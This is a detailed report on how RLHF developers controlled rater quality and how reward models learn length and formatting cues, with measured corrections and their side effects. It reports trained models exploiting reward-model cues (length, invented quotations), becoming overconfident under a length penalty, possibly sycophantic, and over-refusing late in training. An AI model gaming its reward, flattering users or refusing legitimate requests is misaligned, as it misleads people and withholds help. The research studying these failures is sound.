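Several early RLHF projects relied on a few dozen raters whom the researchers tested, trained and talked to, whereas crowdsourcing requesters dealt with large numbers of strangers. Careless raters were easier to notice in these small groups. The researchers also had more influence over what counted as a good judgment, because their main check was usually whether raters agreed with them.

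### Contractors comparing video clips

Christiano and colleagues described each task to their contractors in one or two sentences, such as making a simulated robot move to the right as fast as possible. Before rating an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes. From each pair of clips, they chose the one in which "better things happen", judging only what they could see. They could answer "tie", which counted as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which removed the pair from the data.

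The games and simulated robot tasks had true scores, so the researchers could compare the contractors with an artificial judge that always chose the higher-scoring clip. In the robot tasks, human judgments usually ranged from half as efficient as artificial ones to equally efficient. In most of the Atari games, they worked about as well as the same number of artificial judgments or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer artificial ones. The researchers suggest three possible causes for the shortfall: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that bunched the labels around a few kinds of situation. They did not measure how much each contributed, so the results can't show whether any contractors got tired.

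One robot learned better from human judgments than from the true score. The researchers had told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to move, so the benefit came as much from the instructions as from the raters.

### A shortcut the researchers missed

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used human choices to train a language model to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The model learned to copy whole sentences from the original text, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the human ones, 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news articles.

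The researchers told raters to penalize inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the researchers found no false statements in 55 of the 60 summaries they checked. But they also point out that looking for copied text is very easy, so raters who mainly did that could work quickly. They say they missed this behavior because collecting judgments continuously while the model trained made quality control harder.

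The project's checks included questions with known answers and sending 5% of queries to five raters each. Agreement between raters would not have exposed a shortcut they all used. Raters who look for copied text are all biased in the same direction, whereas *How Humans Help LLMs* assumes that unmonitored raters will save effort by answering at random.

The raters may have been right. In their next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that a new team of raters also preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the human summaries. The researchers checked these judgments themselves and generally agreed, so the human summaries may have been poor.

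### Training raters to agree with researchers

Stiennon and colleagues changed how they worked with raters by collecting judgments in large batches and giving new raters paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, raters learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why, much as crowd workers do with visible gold. Raters who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement could stay.

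During the main work, 10% to 20% of each rater's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters. The researchers also answered raters' questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls. They dismissed the lowest performers. Raters earned an hourly wage, which reduced the incentive to rush, although the minimum speed may have restored some of it.

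The researchers also checked whether raters' standards changed over time. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from one fixed model, and the share of raters preferring each stayed roughly constant. This is reasonable evidence against a large change in standards over the project, but it is not evidence against fatigue within a session.

Ouyang and colleagues used four criteria to select raters for InstructGPT. Candidates had to agree with the researchers 75% of the time, a flexible cutoff, both when flagging sensitive text and when ranking answers. They also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, with a target average score of 6 out of 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The 19 raters who answered an anonymous survey generally enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though some found the work repetitive.

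These raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons, which saves time, but all 36 depend on one reading. If a tired rater sorts the answers by length, the dataset gains 36 length-based choices. The researchers found that comparisons from the same ranking were strongly correlated. The reward model overfitted when they shuffled the comparisons together as if they were separate, so they grouped them by prompt.

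The researchers also changed the rating criteria between stages. While collecting training data, they told raters to put helpfulness first. In the final evaluations, they told raters to usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and warned against overly long or rambling answers. Choosing a useful but slightly inaccurate answer could therefore have followed the first set of instructions but violated the second.

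Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe a stricter selection process at Meta, which collected over 1.4 million comparisons. Candidates took four tests:

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style (50 minutes) | 90% on the first part, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for writing |
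| 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with the team on more than 26 |
| Written responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

Content managers also reviewed raters' work by hand. They approved it if it fitted the conversation, followed the prompt's instructions, contained no writing errors and avoided certain kinds of harmful content. None of these criteria required them to check facts.

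### Judging raters by their writing

For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers recruited experienced Mechanical Turk workers, who chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn (Bai, Jones et al., 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). About 20 people produced 80% of the early data. The researchers kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated messages, rather than selecting people by the quality of their choices, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges.

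The developers considered gold questions, which have known answers, but open-ended conversations and frequent changes to the models made a fixed set of answers hard to use. They also asked workers to review each other's choices. Workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to compare, so selecting by agreement would have penalized some of the most ambitious writers.

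The theory about good writers received little support. On about 320 comparisons, the workers agreed with the researchers only 63% of the time. They often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, although the detailed instructions told them to be very suspicious of links. A link makes an answer look well sourced even to someone who doesn't click on it. The researchers say they did not expect workers to do much fact-checking.

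Workers on the team from Mechanical Turk earned money per task, while those hired through the freelancing site Upwork could earn an hourly rate. The researchers aimed to pay well above California's minimum wage, raised the rate for slower tasks and paid bonuses when workers lost time to technical problems. The two platforms supplied similar numbers of regular workers, but those on Mechanical Turk made 80% to 85% of the weekly comparisons, partly because their pay rewarded speed. The researchers report no comparison of the accuracy of the two groups' choices, which would have given a rough indication of how much working faster reduced accuracy.

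### What the agreement rates compare

Published agreement rates look similar but measure different things:

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers, on summaries from one model | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other, on the same kind of pair | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with each other, in the training data | 72% |
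| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowd workers with researchers | 63% |

Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time. Agreement also depends on how hard the pairs are to judge. In the summarization project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A difference of a few percentage points between projects is therefore weak evidence of a difference between their raters.

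The researchers in that project agreed with each other no more often than raters agreed with them, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement. When the researchers discussed a comparison first, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have revealed details that one of them had missed, or one may have persuaded the other.

In the InstructGPT study, the unscreened raters, who supplied no training data, agreed with each other more often than the screened raters did. The unscreened raters may have judged easier pairs, so this doesn't show that screening reduced agreement, but it provides no evidence that screening helped.

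High agreement between raters doesn't prove that they are accurate. Suppose two raters each choose the longer answer 90% of the time, regardless of content, and the longer answer is better in half of the pairs. They agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, but each is right only half the time. Two careful raters who are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A developer who selected for agreement would keep the two less accurate raters.

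Comparing raters with researchers exposes raters who choose by length only if the researchers judge differently. For example, a researcher who is right 80% of the time would agree with such a rater on half of the pairs, which would reveal the problem. A researcher who also skimmed and chose by length would agree with the rater on 82% of the pairs and miss the problem.

Combining votes has the same limitation. Stiennon and colleagues found that a vote of three raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single rater. To see what this implies, suppose each pair has one answer that people tend to settle on, and that raters and researchers each choose it with probability p. Two people then agree with probability:

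p² + (1 − p)²

If raters and researchers are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, 72% agreement implies that each chooses the settled answer 83% of the time. The majority of three raters would then choose it 92% of the time and agree with one researcher 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. The improvement is about what averaging out individual mistakes would produce. But the calculation would look the same if raters and researchers all leaned toward longer summaries, because the settled answer would then often be the longer one.

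Whether raters should agree with researchers depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment from raters who supply evidence and raters who have some authority of their own. Disagreement is an error if raters stand in for the designers, but if they are supposed to have a say in how the model behaves, removing those who disagree denies them that say.

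### Ties and weak preferences

Developers also disagreed about what to do with comparisons that raters found close. Raters are most likely to rely on surface cues in these cases, because they have little else to base the choice on.

Bai and colleagues let raters show how strongly they preferred a reply, discarded comparisons with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight. Stiennon and colleagues had raters record their confidence on a nine-point scale and tested whether discarding uncertain judgments helped. Those judgments were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model was more accurate when they were included. Leaving out raters with lower agreement did not help either.

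This is the most direct evidence against aggressive filtering, but the researchers measured the reward model's accuracy against other judgments from the same team. If the raters shared a preference for length, a reward model that learned that preference would appear more accurate.

Touvron and colleagues made raters choose one of two answers and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Their helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the strongest preferences in its test data but only 54.7% of the weakest, barely more than chance. Raters may have been guessing in the weakest cases, or they may have had real preferences based on details the model couldn't learn.

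Meta used the strength of each preference in training by adding a margin m to the usual penalty:

penalty = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

If the chosen answer leads by one point, the penalty is 0.31 with a margin of m = 0, as in the ordinary formula, and 0.69 with m = 1. The larger penalty pushes the two scores further apart. Meta used larger margins for stronger preferences and found that this could improve accuracy, especially when one answer was clearly better. The method depends on raters reporting their confidence sensibly. If a rater picks the wrong answer and feels certain because it sounds authoritative, that wrong choice gets a large margin.

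### Changing what raters have to do

The format of the question can affect both effort and results. Christiano and colleagues found that raters needed some time just to work out what was happening in a very short clip. Beyond a certain length, rating time increased roughly linearly with clip length, so they used the shortest clips for which this was true. Longer clips were more useful per judgment but less useful per frame. In the robot tasks, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from total scores, because the size of the scores varied so much. They tested this with the true scores, so the result shows a benefit for training, not an improvement in people's judgment.

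Asking raters to score answers instead of ranking them may change which answer they appear to prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites research in which preferences inferred from ratings disagreed significantly with those inferred from rankings, for both people and AI raters. The disagreement doesn't show which format is more accurate.

Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. This revealed ambiguities that raters might otherwise have missed, because a rater who already knows the story can fill in gaps without noticing. The researchers found this step helpful but give no figures for its effect.

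The survey also describes a 2022 proposal to give raters several rules and collect a separate preference for each. In the canal example, a rater would have to compare the answers' accuracy before comparing their completeness, so the number of paragraphs could not decide both judgments at once. Splitting an answer into individual claims would go further, because the rater would have to judge the date by itself. Neither method guarantees that the rater will look the date up. In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, error checkers judged specific faults separately and still missed most factual errors.

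Developers can also ask raters to improve an answer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's raters could edit the answer they preferred, which produced a ranking of edited, chosen and rejected answers. Some of Anthropic's Upwork raters had a similar option. Raters have to find a mistake to correct it, but they can add a heading or smooth a sentence without finding any, so edits could also reinforce a preference for polish.

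### Experts, written criteria and AI assistance

Dataset builders in 2025 gave raters more specific questions and more help. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, a small group of PhD students compared pairs of outputs, using a written criterion for each pair. The builders removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the raters could not agree. They report an agreement index of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

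Removing pairs that raters disagree on makes a benchmark easier to score but also removes some of the hardest comparisons. It could discard a pair because one careful rater spotted an error that the others missed, and it would keep a pair that misled every rater.

The raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* had guidelines and could consult search engines and chatbots. AI judges then used the same guidelines on further comparisons. Each AI judge also saw up to eight examples with human judgments, along with notes on how objective or controversial the comparison was and what a good answer needed. This extends a small amount of careful human work to a much larger dataset, but it could also repeat any mistake the examples share.

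AI raters tend to agree with each other more than people do. *TaP* (2025) tested 300 comparisons in which raters could choose a tie. People agreed with each other almost 80% of the time, and AI raters did so over 90% of the time. Agreement between people and AI raters was around 80% or higher, reaching 90.33% in one case. *TaP* concludes that AI preferences reliably reflect human ones. That conclusion is fair if the aim is to predict human choices, but two models with the same bias toward lists would also agree with each other very often.

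Other researchers choose raters to represent the public, not to agree with the developers. For a survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, the polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of adults in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Each person judged answers to 20 prompts. The researchers acknowledge that people might judge answers to their own prompts by different criteria. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes collecting preferences from ordinary chatbot users, with a built-in quality check. It acknowledges that the improvement better labels bring to the finished model can be hard to measure.

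### Which controls have evidence behind them

Developers adopted many controls without testing them separately. The table lists the main ones from both traditions, with interactive machine learning where it adds one:

| Control | Main target | Where people used it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short breaks | Fatigue | Crowdsourcing | More work on reading tasks; no clear change in accuracy |
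| Limits on session length | Fatigue | Proposed for crowdsourcing | Not measured |
| Repeating the same kind of comparison in each batch | Fatigue and other drift | RLHF | Found no clear drift between batches |
| Showing information about the agent | Loss of interest | Interactive machine learning | More feedback; no significant improvement in agents |
| Showing workers the right answers to gold questions | Satisficing | Crowdsourcing; similar training in RLHF | 1.8 points more accurate at drawing boxes around faces |
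| Selecting raters who agree with researchers | Satisficing | RLHF | Not measured separately |
| Checkable steps before the rating | Satisficing | Crowdsourcing | Invalid comments fell from 48.6% to 2.5% |
| Hourly pay | Satisficing | Crowdsourcing, RLHF | Not measured separately |
| Several raters per item | Individual mistakes | Crowdsourcing, some RLHF | Agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77% |
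| Showing each system equally often on each side | Surface cues (position) | Crowdsourcing | Balances a known bias; effect calculated, not tested |
| Warnings about links and made-up facts | Surface cues | RLHF | Not measured |
| Written criteria for each comparison | Surface cues | Recent preference datasets | Not measured separately |

The best-tested controls address low effort and individual mistakes. There is much less evidence for controls against surface cues, except for balancing which side each response appears on, and that does not correct for length or tone.

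### Did RLHF developers ignore earlier research?

The citations give this claim some support. Christiano and colleagues cite Knox and Stone's TAMER only to compare algorithms and task difficulty, and don't discuss what Knox and Stone learned about the human trainers. The related-work sections by Stiennon and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues cover training methods, summarization and alignment, but not rater behavior. Bai and colleagues cite no studies of raters from crowdsourcing or interactive machine learning.

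Stiennon and colleagues used training with known answers, shared questions, performance feedback and hourly pay, all familiar from crowdsourcing research. Bai and colleagues describe gold questions and agreement checks as common practice and explain why they were hard to use in open-ended conversations. Developers may have learned these methods from data vendors, the platforms or their own mistakes, as the summarization team did after the copying problem.

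Some of the four projects' omissions were reasonable. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgment per comparison to cover more comparisons. Their agreement rates imply a rater accuracy of about 83% if every pair is equally difficult, which is close to the level at which Ipeirotis recommends a single label. Little evidence supported breaks and session limits when these projects began. However, none of the four projects describes estimating each rater's pattern of errors, which could have corrected for a habit such as favoring the left side.

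Papers on crowdsourcing and RLHF now cite each other more. *Users as Annotators* draws on the 2018 survey by Daniel and colleagues, and *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2024) cites the main RLHF papers. Developers have therefore used some earlier research on quality control, but they seem to have made less use of research on how raters behave over time. Ouyang and colleagues' rating interface displayed the total time spent, so OpenAI may have had the data to check whether judgments changed during a session. Their paper gives agreement rates for the whole project, but not by hour or by number of items already judged.

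## How reward models learn surface cues, and the corrections for length and style

Training a language model on a reward model that favors length can make its answers longer than any rater wanted. Developers and leaderboard operators have tried several corrections for length and formatting. Some work, but reducing one surface cue can also change others or make the answers worse.

### What the scores inherit

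In the formula for attention and cues, a rater's choice depends on a·dq + b·ds. The Bradley-Terry model treats the same quantity as the difference between two scores. With enough comparisons, the fitted reward model is therefore

r = a·q + b·s

where q is an answer's quality and s is its length.

If raters ignore length (b = 0), lower attention shrinks the gaps between scores but leaves the answers in the same order. At a = 0.3, the gaps are 30% as large as at a = 1.

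If raters also respond to length, the order of the answers depends on b/a, the amount of quality that one unit of length can make up for. With b = 0.5, that is half a unit of quality for attentive raters (a = 1) and 1.67 units for inattentive ones (a = 0.3). In the canal example, the long, wrong answer scores below the right one with attentive raters but 0.2 points above it with inattentive raters, and more comparisons from the inattentive raters would not correct this. Tired or satisficing raters can therefore produce a reward model that favors length more strongly relative to quality, even if their liking for length hasn't changed.

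The ratio also determines how closely the scores follow length. If quality and length vary independently, the correlation between reward and length is b/√(a² + b²), which is 0.45 for the attentive raters and 0.86 for the inattentive ones.

### How training finds long answers

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), up to a constant, where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Lamparth and colleagues work out the simple case in which the features of a model's answers follow bell curves. If the reward is a × quality + b × length, and quality and length are independent with standard deviations of 1, training raises average quality by a/λ and average length by b/λ.

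With λ = 0.5 and attentive raters, quality rises by 2 standard deviations and length by 1. With inattentive raters, quality rises by only 0.6, but length still rises by 1. A developer disappointed with the quality might weaken the penalty to λ = 0.15. Quality would again rise by 2, but length would rise by 3.3, making the average answer longer than 99.9% of the original ones. Without the cue, the weaker penalty would have restored quality without affecting length.

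This calculation assumes that every extra unit of length earns the same reward, which isn't quite true of real reward models. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fitted a curve to the relationship between length and reward. They found that reward rose steadily with length among short answers, leveled off among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly among the longest.

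### Length in the reward models of 2023

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical forum (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). Only the first set came from raters. The win rates in the table are against the model before RLHF, according to AI judges:

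| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

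Each correlation is across eight answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't come from some prompts needing longer answers than others. If length and quality were unrelated, a correlation of 0.72 would mean that b was slightly larger than a.

The WebGPT raters preferred the longer answer only a little more than half the time, which doesn't by itself explain the strong correlation. The reward models seem to have learned little from most pairs. The WebGPT model predicted the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time, and most of its predictions were close to even. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. In the formula, a is then low even if the raters read carefully, because the reward model failed to learn what they saw in the answers.

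Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other improvements by sorting answers into groups 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the rise within groups accounted for only 2% of the total gain, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The 2% figure is unreliable, however, because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. In another run, with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the share was 15%. Length mattered less on Stack, possibly because the answers there were already near the length limit.

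In the last row of the table, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward at a target length. Models trained this way did about as well as those trained on the reward models. This suggests that the reward models contributed little beyond length, but it doesn't show that the AI judges considered only length. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model produced longer answers than training on length did (an average of 141 tokens, compared with 118) but a lower win rate (48%, compared with 56%). The researchers think the penalty for moving away from the original model kept the trained model from repeating itself, so it had to add length by being more descriptive. Without that penalty, the win rate fell to 53%.

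### Newer reward models

Length has much less influence on some recent reward models. Lamparth and colleagues measured the same kind of correlation, among answers to one prompt, in five reward models. For the one from 2023, it was 0.17 on general prompts and 0.30 on school mathematics. For the four newer ones, it was between −0.06 and 0.13 on general prompts and close to zero on mathematics. These figures are only roughly comparable with those of Singhal and colleagues, who used different prompts and answers, but the difference is large. Three of the newer models come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 collection, whose builders selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million.

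Other cues remained after the selection. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit in which Zifan Wang and others found that one of these Skywork models gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words and to answers with an invented quotation from a named official. An AI judge, by contrast, rated both kinds of answer worse.

Reward models still do badly when style and preference conflict. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected votes from the Arena website (formerly Chatbot Arena) in which people had chosen against the usual style cues. Five reward models agreed with those votes only 33% of the time on average. A low score is expected because the test contains only exceptions to the usual style preferences, but a reward model that ignored style should agree more than half the time.

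### Balancing, separating and penalizing

One way to correct a reward model is to balance its training data. For each difference in length, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. A language model trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than before RLHF, and AI judges preferred them to the answers from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. But on WebGPT the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, hardly better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62.

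A less direct change to the data worked more consistently. The researchers added pairs in which an answer to the prompt, even a rejected one, was labeled better than a good answer to some other prompt. Length doesn't identify the better answer in these pairs, so the reward model has to learn whether an answer fits the prompt. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 with no loss of accuracy.

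Another approach, ODIN (2024), gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the developer trains the two together and then uses only the quality output. Zhao and colleagues' own method first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small second model to predict its scores from length alone. The reward model then learns to fit the raters' choices while keeping its scores unrelated to those predictions. Training alternates between the two models so that the second can find any remaining dependence on length.

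In this dataset, raters chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs. A reward model that only counted words would get those pairs right and the rest wrong. After the correction, accuracy fell on the pairs where raters chose the longer answer, rose on the others, and fell slightly overall. A small drop in overall accuracy therefore doesn't mean the correction failed, because favoring longer answers also raises accuracy on the test data.

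The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each word or token. In the canal example with inattentive raters, subtracting 0.5 points per unit of length turns the wrong answer's 0.2-point lead into a 0.3-point deficit. When Singhal and colleagues tried this kind of penalty, training failed on two of the three datasets. On the third, RLCD, the penalty shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but AI judges preferred them to the ordinary RLHF answers only 44% of the time.

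### Correcting a leaderboard

Length and style can also distort comparisons between finished models. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. In 2024, Yann Dubois and others introduced a length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval. They fit a regression that predicts GPT-4's choices from the model and the difference in length, then used it to estimate how often the model would win if the answers were equally long. The length term is tanh(difference / standard deviation of the differences), which stays between −1 and 1, so one extremely long answer can't dominate the result.

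Arena ranks models by the votes of its visitors. In August 2024 its operators introduced style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength β and predicts votes from the difference in strengths. Style control adds a term for each difference in style:

P(A wins) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁·z₁ + γ₂·z₂ + γ₃·z₃ + γ₄·z₄)

The four z terms cover length and the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. Each is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, then rescaled so that the coefficients γ are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the measure proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between short answers than between long ones. Before rescaling, the term is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

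| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | | | |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that, between equally strong models, an answer one unit longer wins 56% of the time. The formatting coefficients shrink when the regression includes length, because formatted answers tend to be long. In the French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed, bold text had a slightly larger association than length. The two analyses scale their features differently and cover different visitors and models, so the order of the cues may vary.

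Style control moved some models a long way in the rankings:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

How much a model's rank changes depends on both the coefficients and how unusual its style is. Controlling for length alone moves Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moves it to 8th.

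*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone, as classified by an AI model, to Arena's regression. Length still had by far the largest coefficient (0.238). A very positive tone helped slightly (0.029), a negative one hurt slightly (−0.043), and emojis made almost no difference. In the resulting ranking, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick lost places, and Claude 3.7 gained some. The researchers announced plans to offer this version for every category of prompt. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another public leaderboard that uses style control.

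### When a correction removes quality

The main objection to all these corrections is that length is sometimes a sign of quality, and a correction can remove that part too. Suppose longer answers tend to be better, so that each unit of length comes with ρ units of quality. An analyst who sees the raters' choices and the lengths, but not the quality, will measure a length effect of about b + a·ρ. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, that is 0.8. Only 0.5 of it is the raters' liking for length, but the correction subtracts all 0.8:

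r = q + 0.5·s − 0.8·s = q − 0.3·s

An answer that is one unit longer, and 0.3 units better because of what it adds, now gets no credit for the improvement.

LMSYS acknowledge that controlling for length can remove credit for useful content. In their example of a reasoning question, writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. If a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival with answers one unit shorter, controlling for length reduces that to 54%. But if the extra length was all useful reasoning, 60% was the fairer figure. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials, which could separate the effect of length from that of quality. Without such trials, the controlled ranking shows how models compare at equal length and formatting, which is not necessarily how good their answers are.

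Testing a reward model on pairs where style helps and pairs where it misleads is one way to see what a correction removes. The benchmark RM-Bench does this by presenting right and wrong answers in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used RM-Bench to correct a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's errors on the benchmark. They then reweighted the pairs to lower accuracy where style favored the right answer and raise it where style favored the wrong one, and retrained the model. In a second version, they set separate targets for each subject, such as code or safety.

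The last two columns of the table separate quality from the style cue. They use the first and third accuracy columns in the same way as the two results for Bing's green page.

| Training | Style favors right answer | Same style | Style favors wrong answer | Quality term | Cue term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.65 | 0.38 |
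| Reweighted by subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The first reweighting removed about two-thirds of the cue and a fifth of the quality term. The second removed less of the cue but kept nearly all of the quality term. So the objection is right that a strong correction can lose some quality, but here the loss was much smaller than the reduction in the cue.

However, the researchers used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result, which probably overstates the method's benefit. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the first version and 4.3 with the second. The first version also did much worse on questions that sound sensitive but that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced this to a small group of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing them.

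### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

A correction can also change the language model in unintended ways. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using a Skywork reward model, subtracting c points of reward for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each of three values of c. They tested the resulting models on multiple-choice questions and on trivia questions that each model had to answer in its own words, stating its confidence.

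| | Before training | c = 0 | c = 4 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. At c = 8 the model was wrong more often and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence 65% of the time, down from 72%. Training without the penalty caused none of this, so the penalty was responsible, not RLHF in general. The penalty looked successful on length and multiple-choice accuracy, so a developer who checked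 only those would have missed the harm.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that the correction removes one cue and training then exploits another. Their explanation is that hedges take up words and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, so a model trained to be brief drops the hedges first.

The loss of accuracy is better established than this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the overconfidence came from the model getting more questions wrong. The researchers did not directly test whether training rewarded confidence more than before, and pressure to be brief may have damaged the answers in some other way. The experiment used one small language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The four runs at c = 8 varied enough that the 95% interval for trivia accuracy is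 29% to 52%, and the changes at c = 4 could have been due to chance.

Correcting for length could change other cues too. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict and whom other readers had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty might therefore favor sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment. They also cite a 2025 paper by Yuchun Miao and others, who tried a similar penalty on three models and found that answers still got worse late in training, this time because the models refused too often.

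### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by checking whether its scores still correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that replaces one cue with another or makes the answers worse, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

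The proof constructs several cases that look identical on the test set but turn out differently after training. Suppose the reward is the sum of length, confident tone and quality, and the correction removes length:

before: r = length + tone + quality

after: r = tone + quality

In the test set, the three features are unrelated and the corrected scores have no correlation with length, so the correction passes. But the features may be related in the answers the language model writes. If its longer answers are usually less confident, rewarding length also lowered confidence, and removing that reward raises it. If the features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and λ = 1, removing the reward for length changes the average of each other feature by exactly minus its correlation with length.

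Four language models trained with the same corrected reward model could therefore end up like this:

| Correlation of length with tone | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confident tone | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better, but more confident in tone |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

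Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test set, so every score computed from them is also the same. Only the language model's writing habits differ. The last row illustrates the earlier objection about quality, because the correction discouraged this model's longer answers even though they were better.

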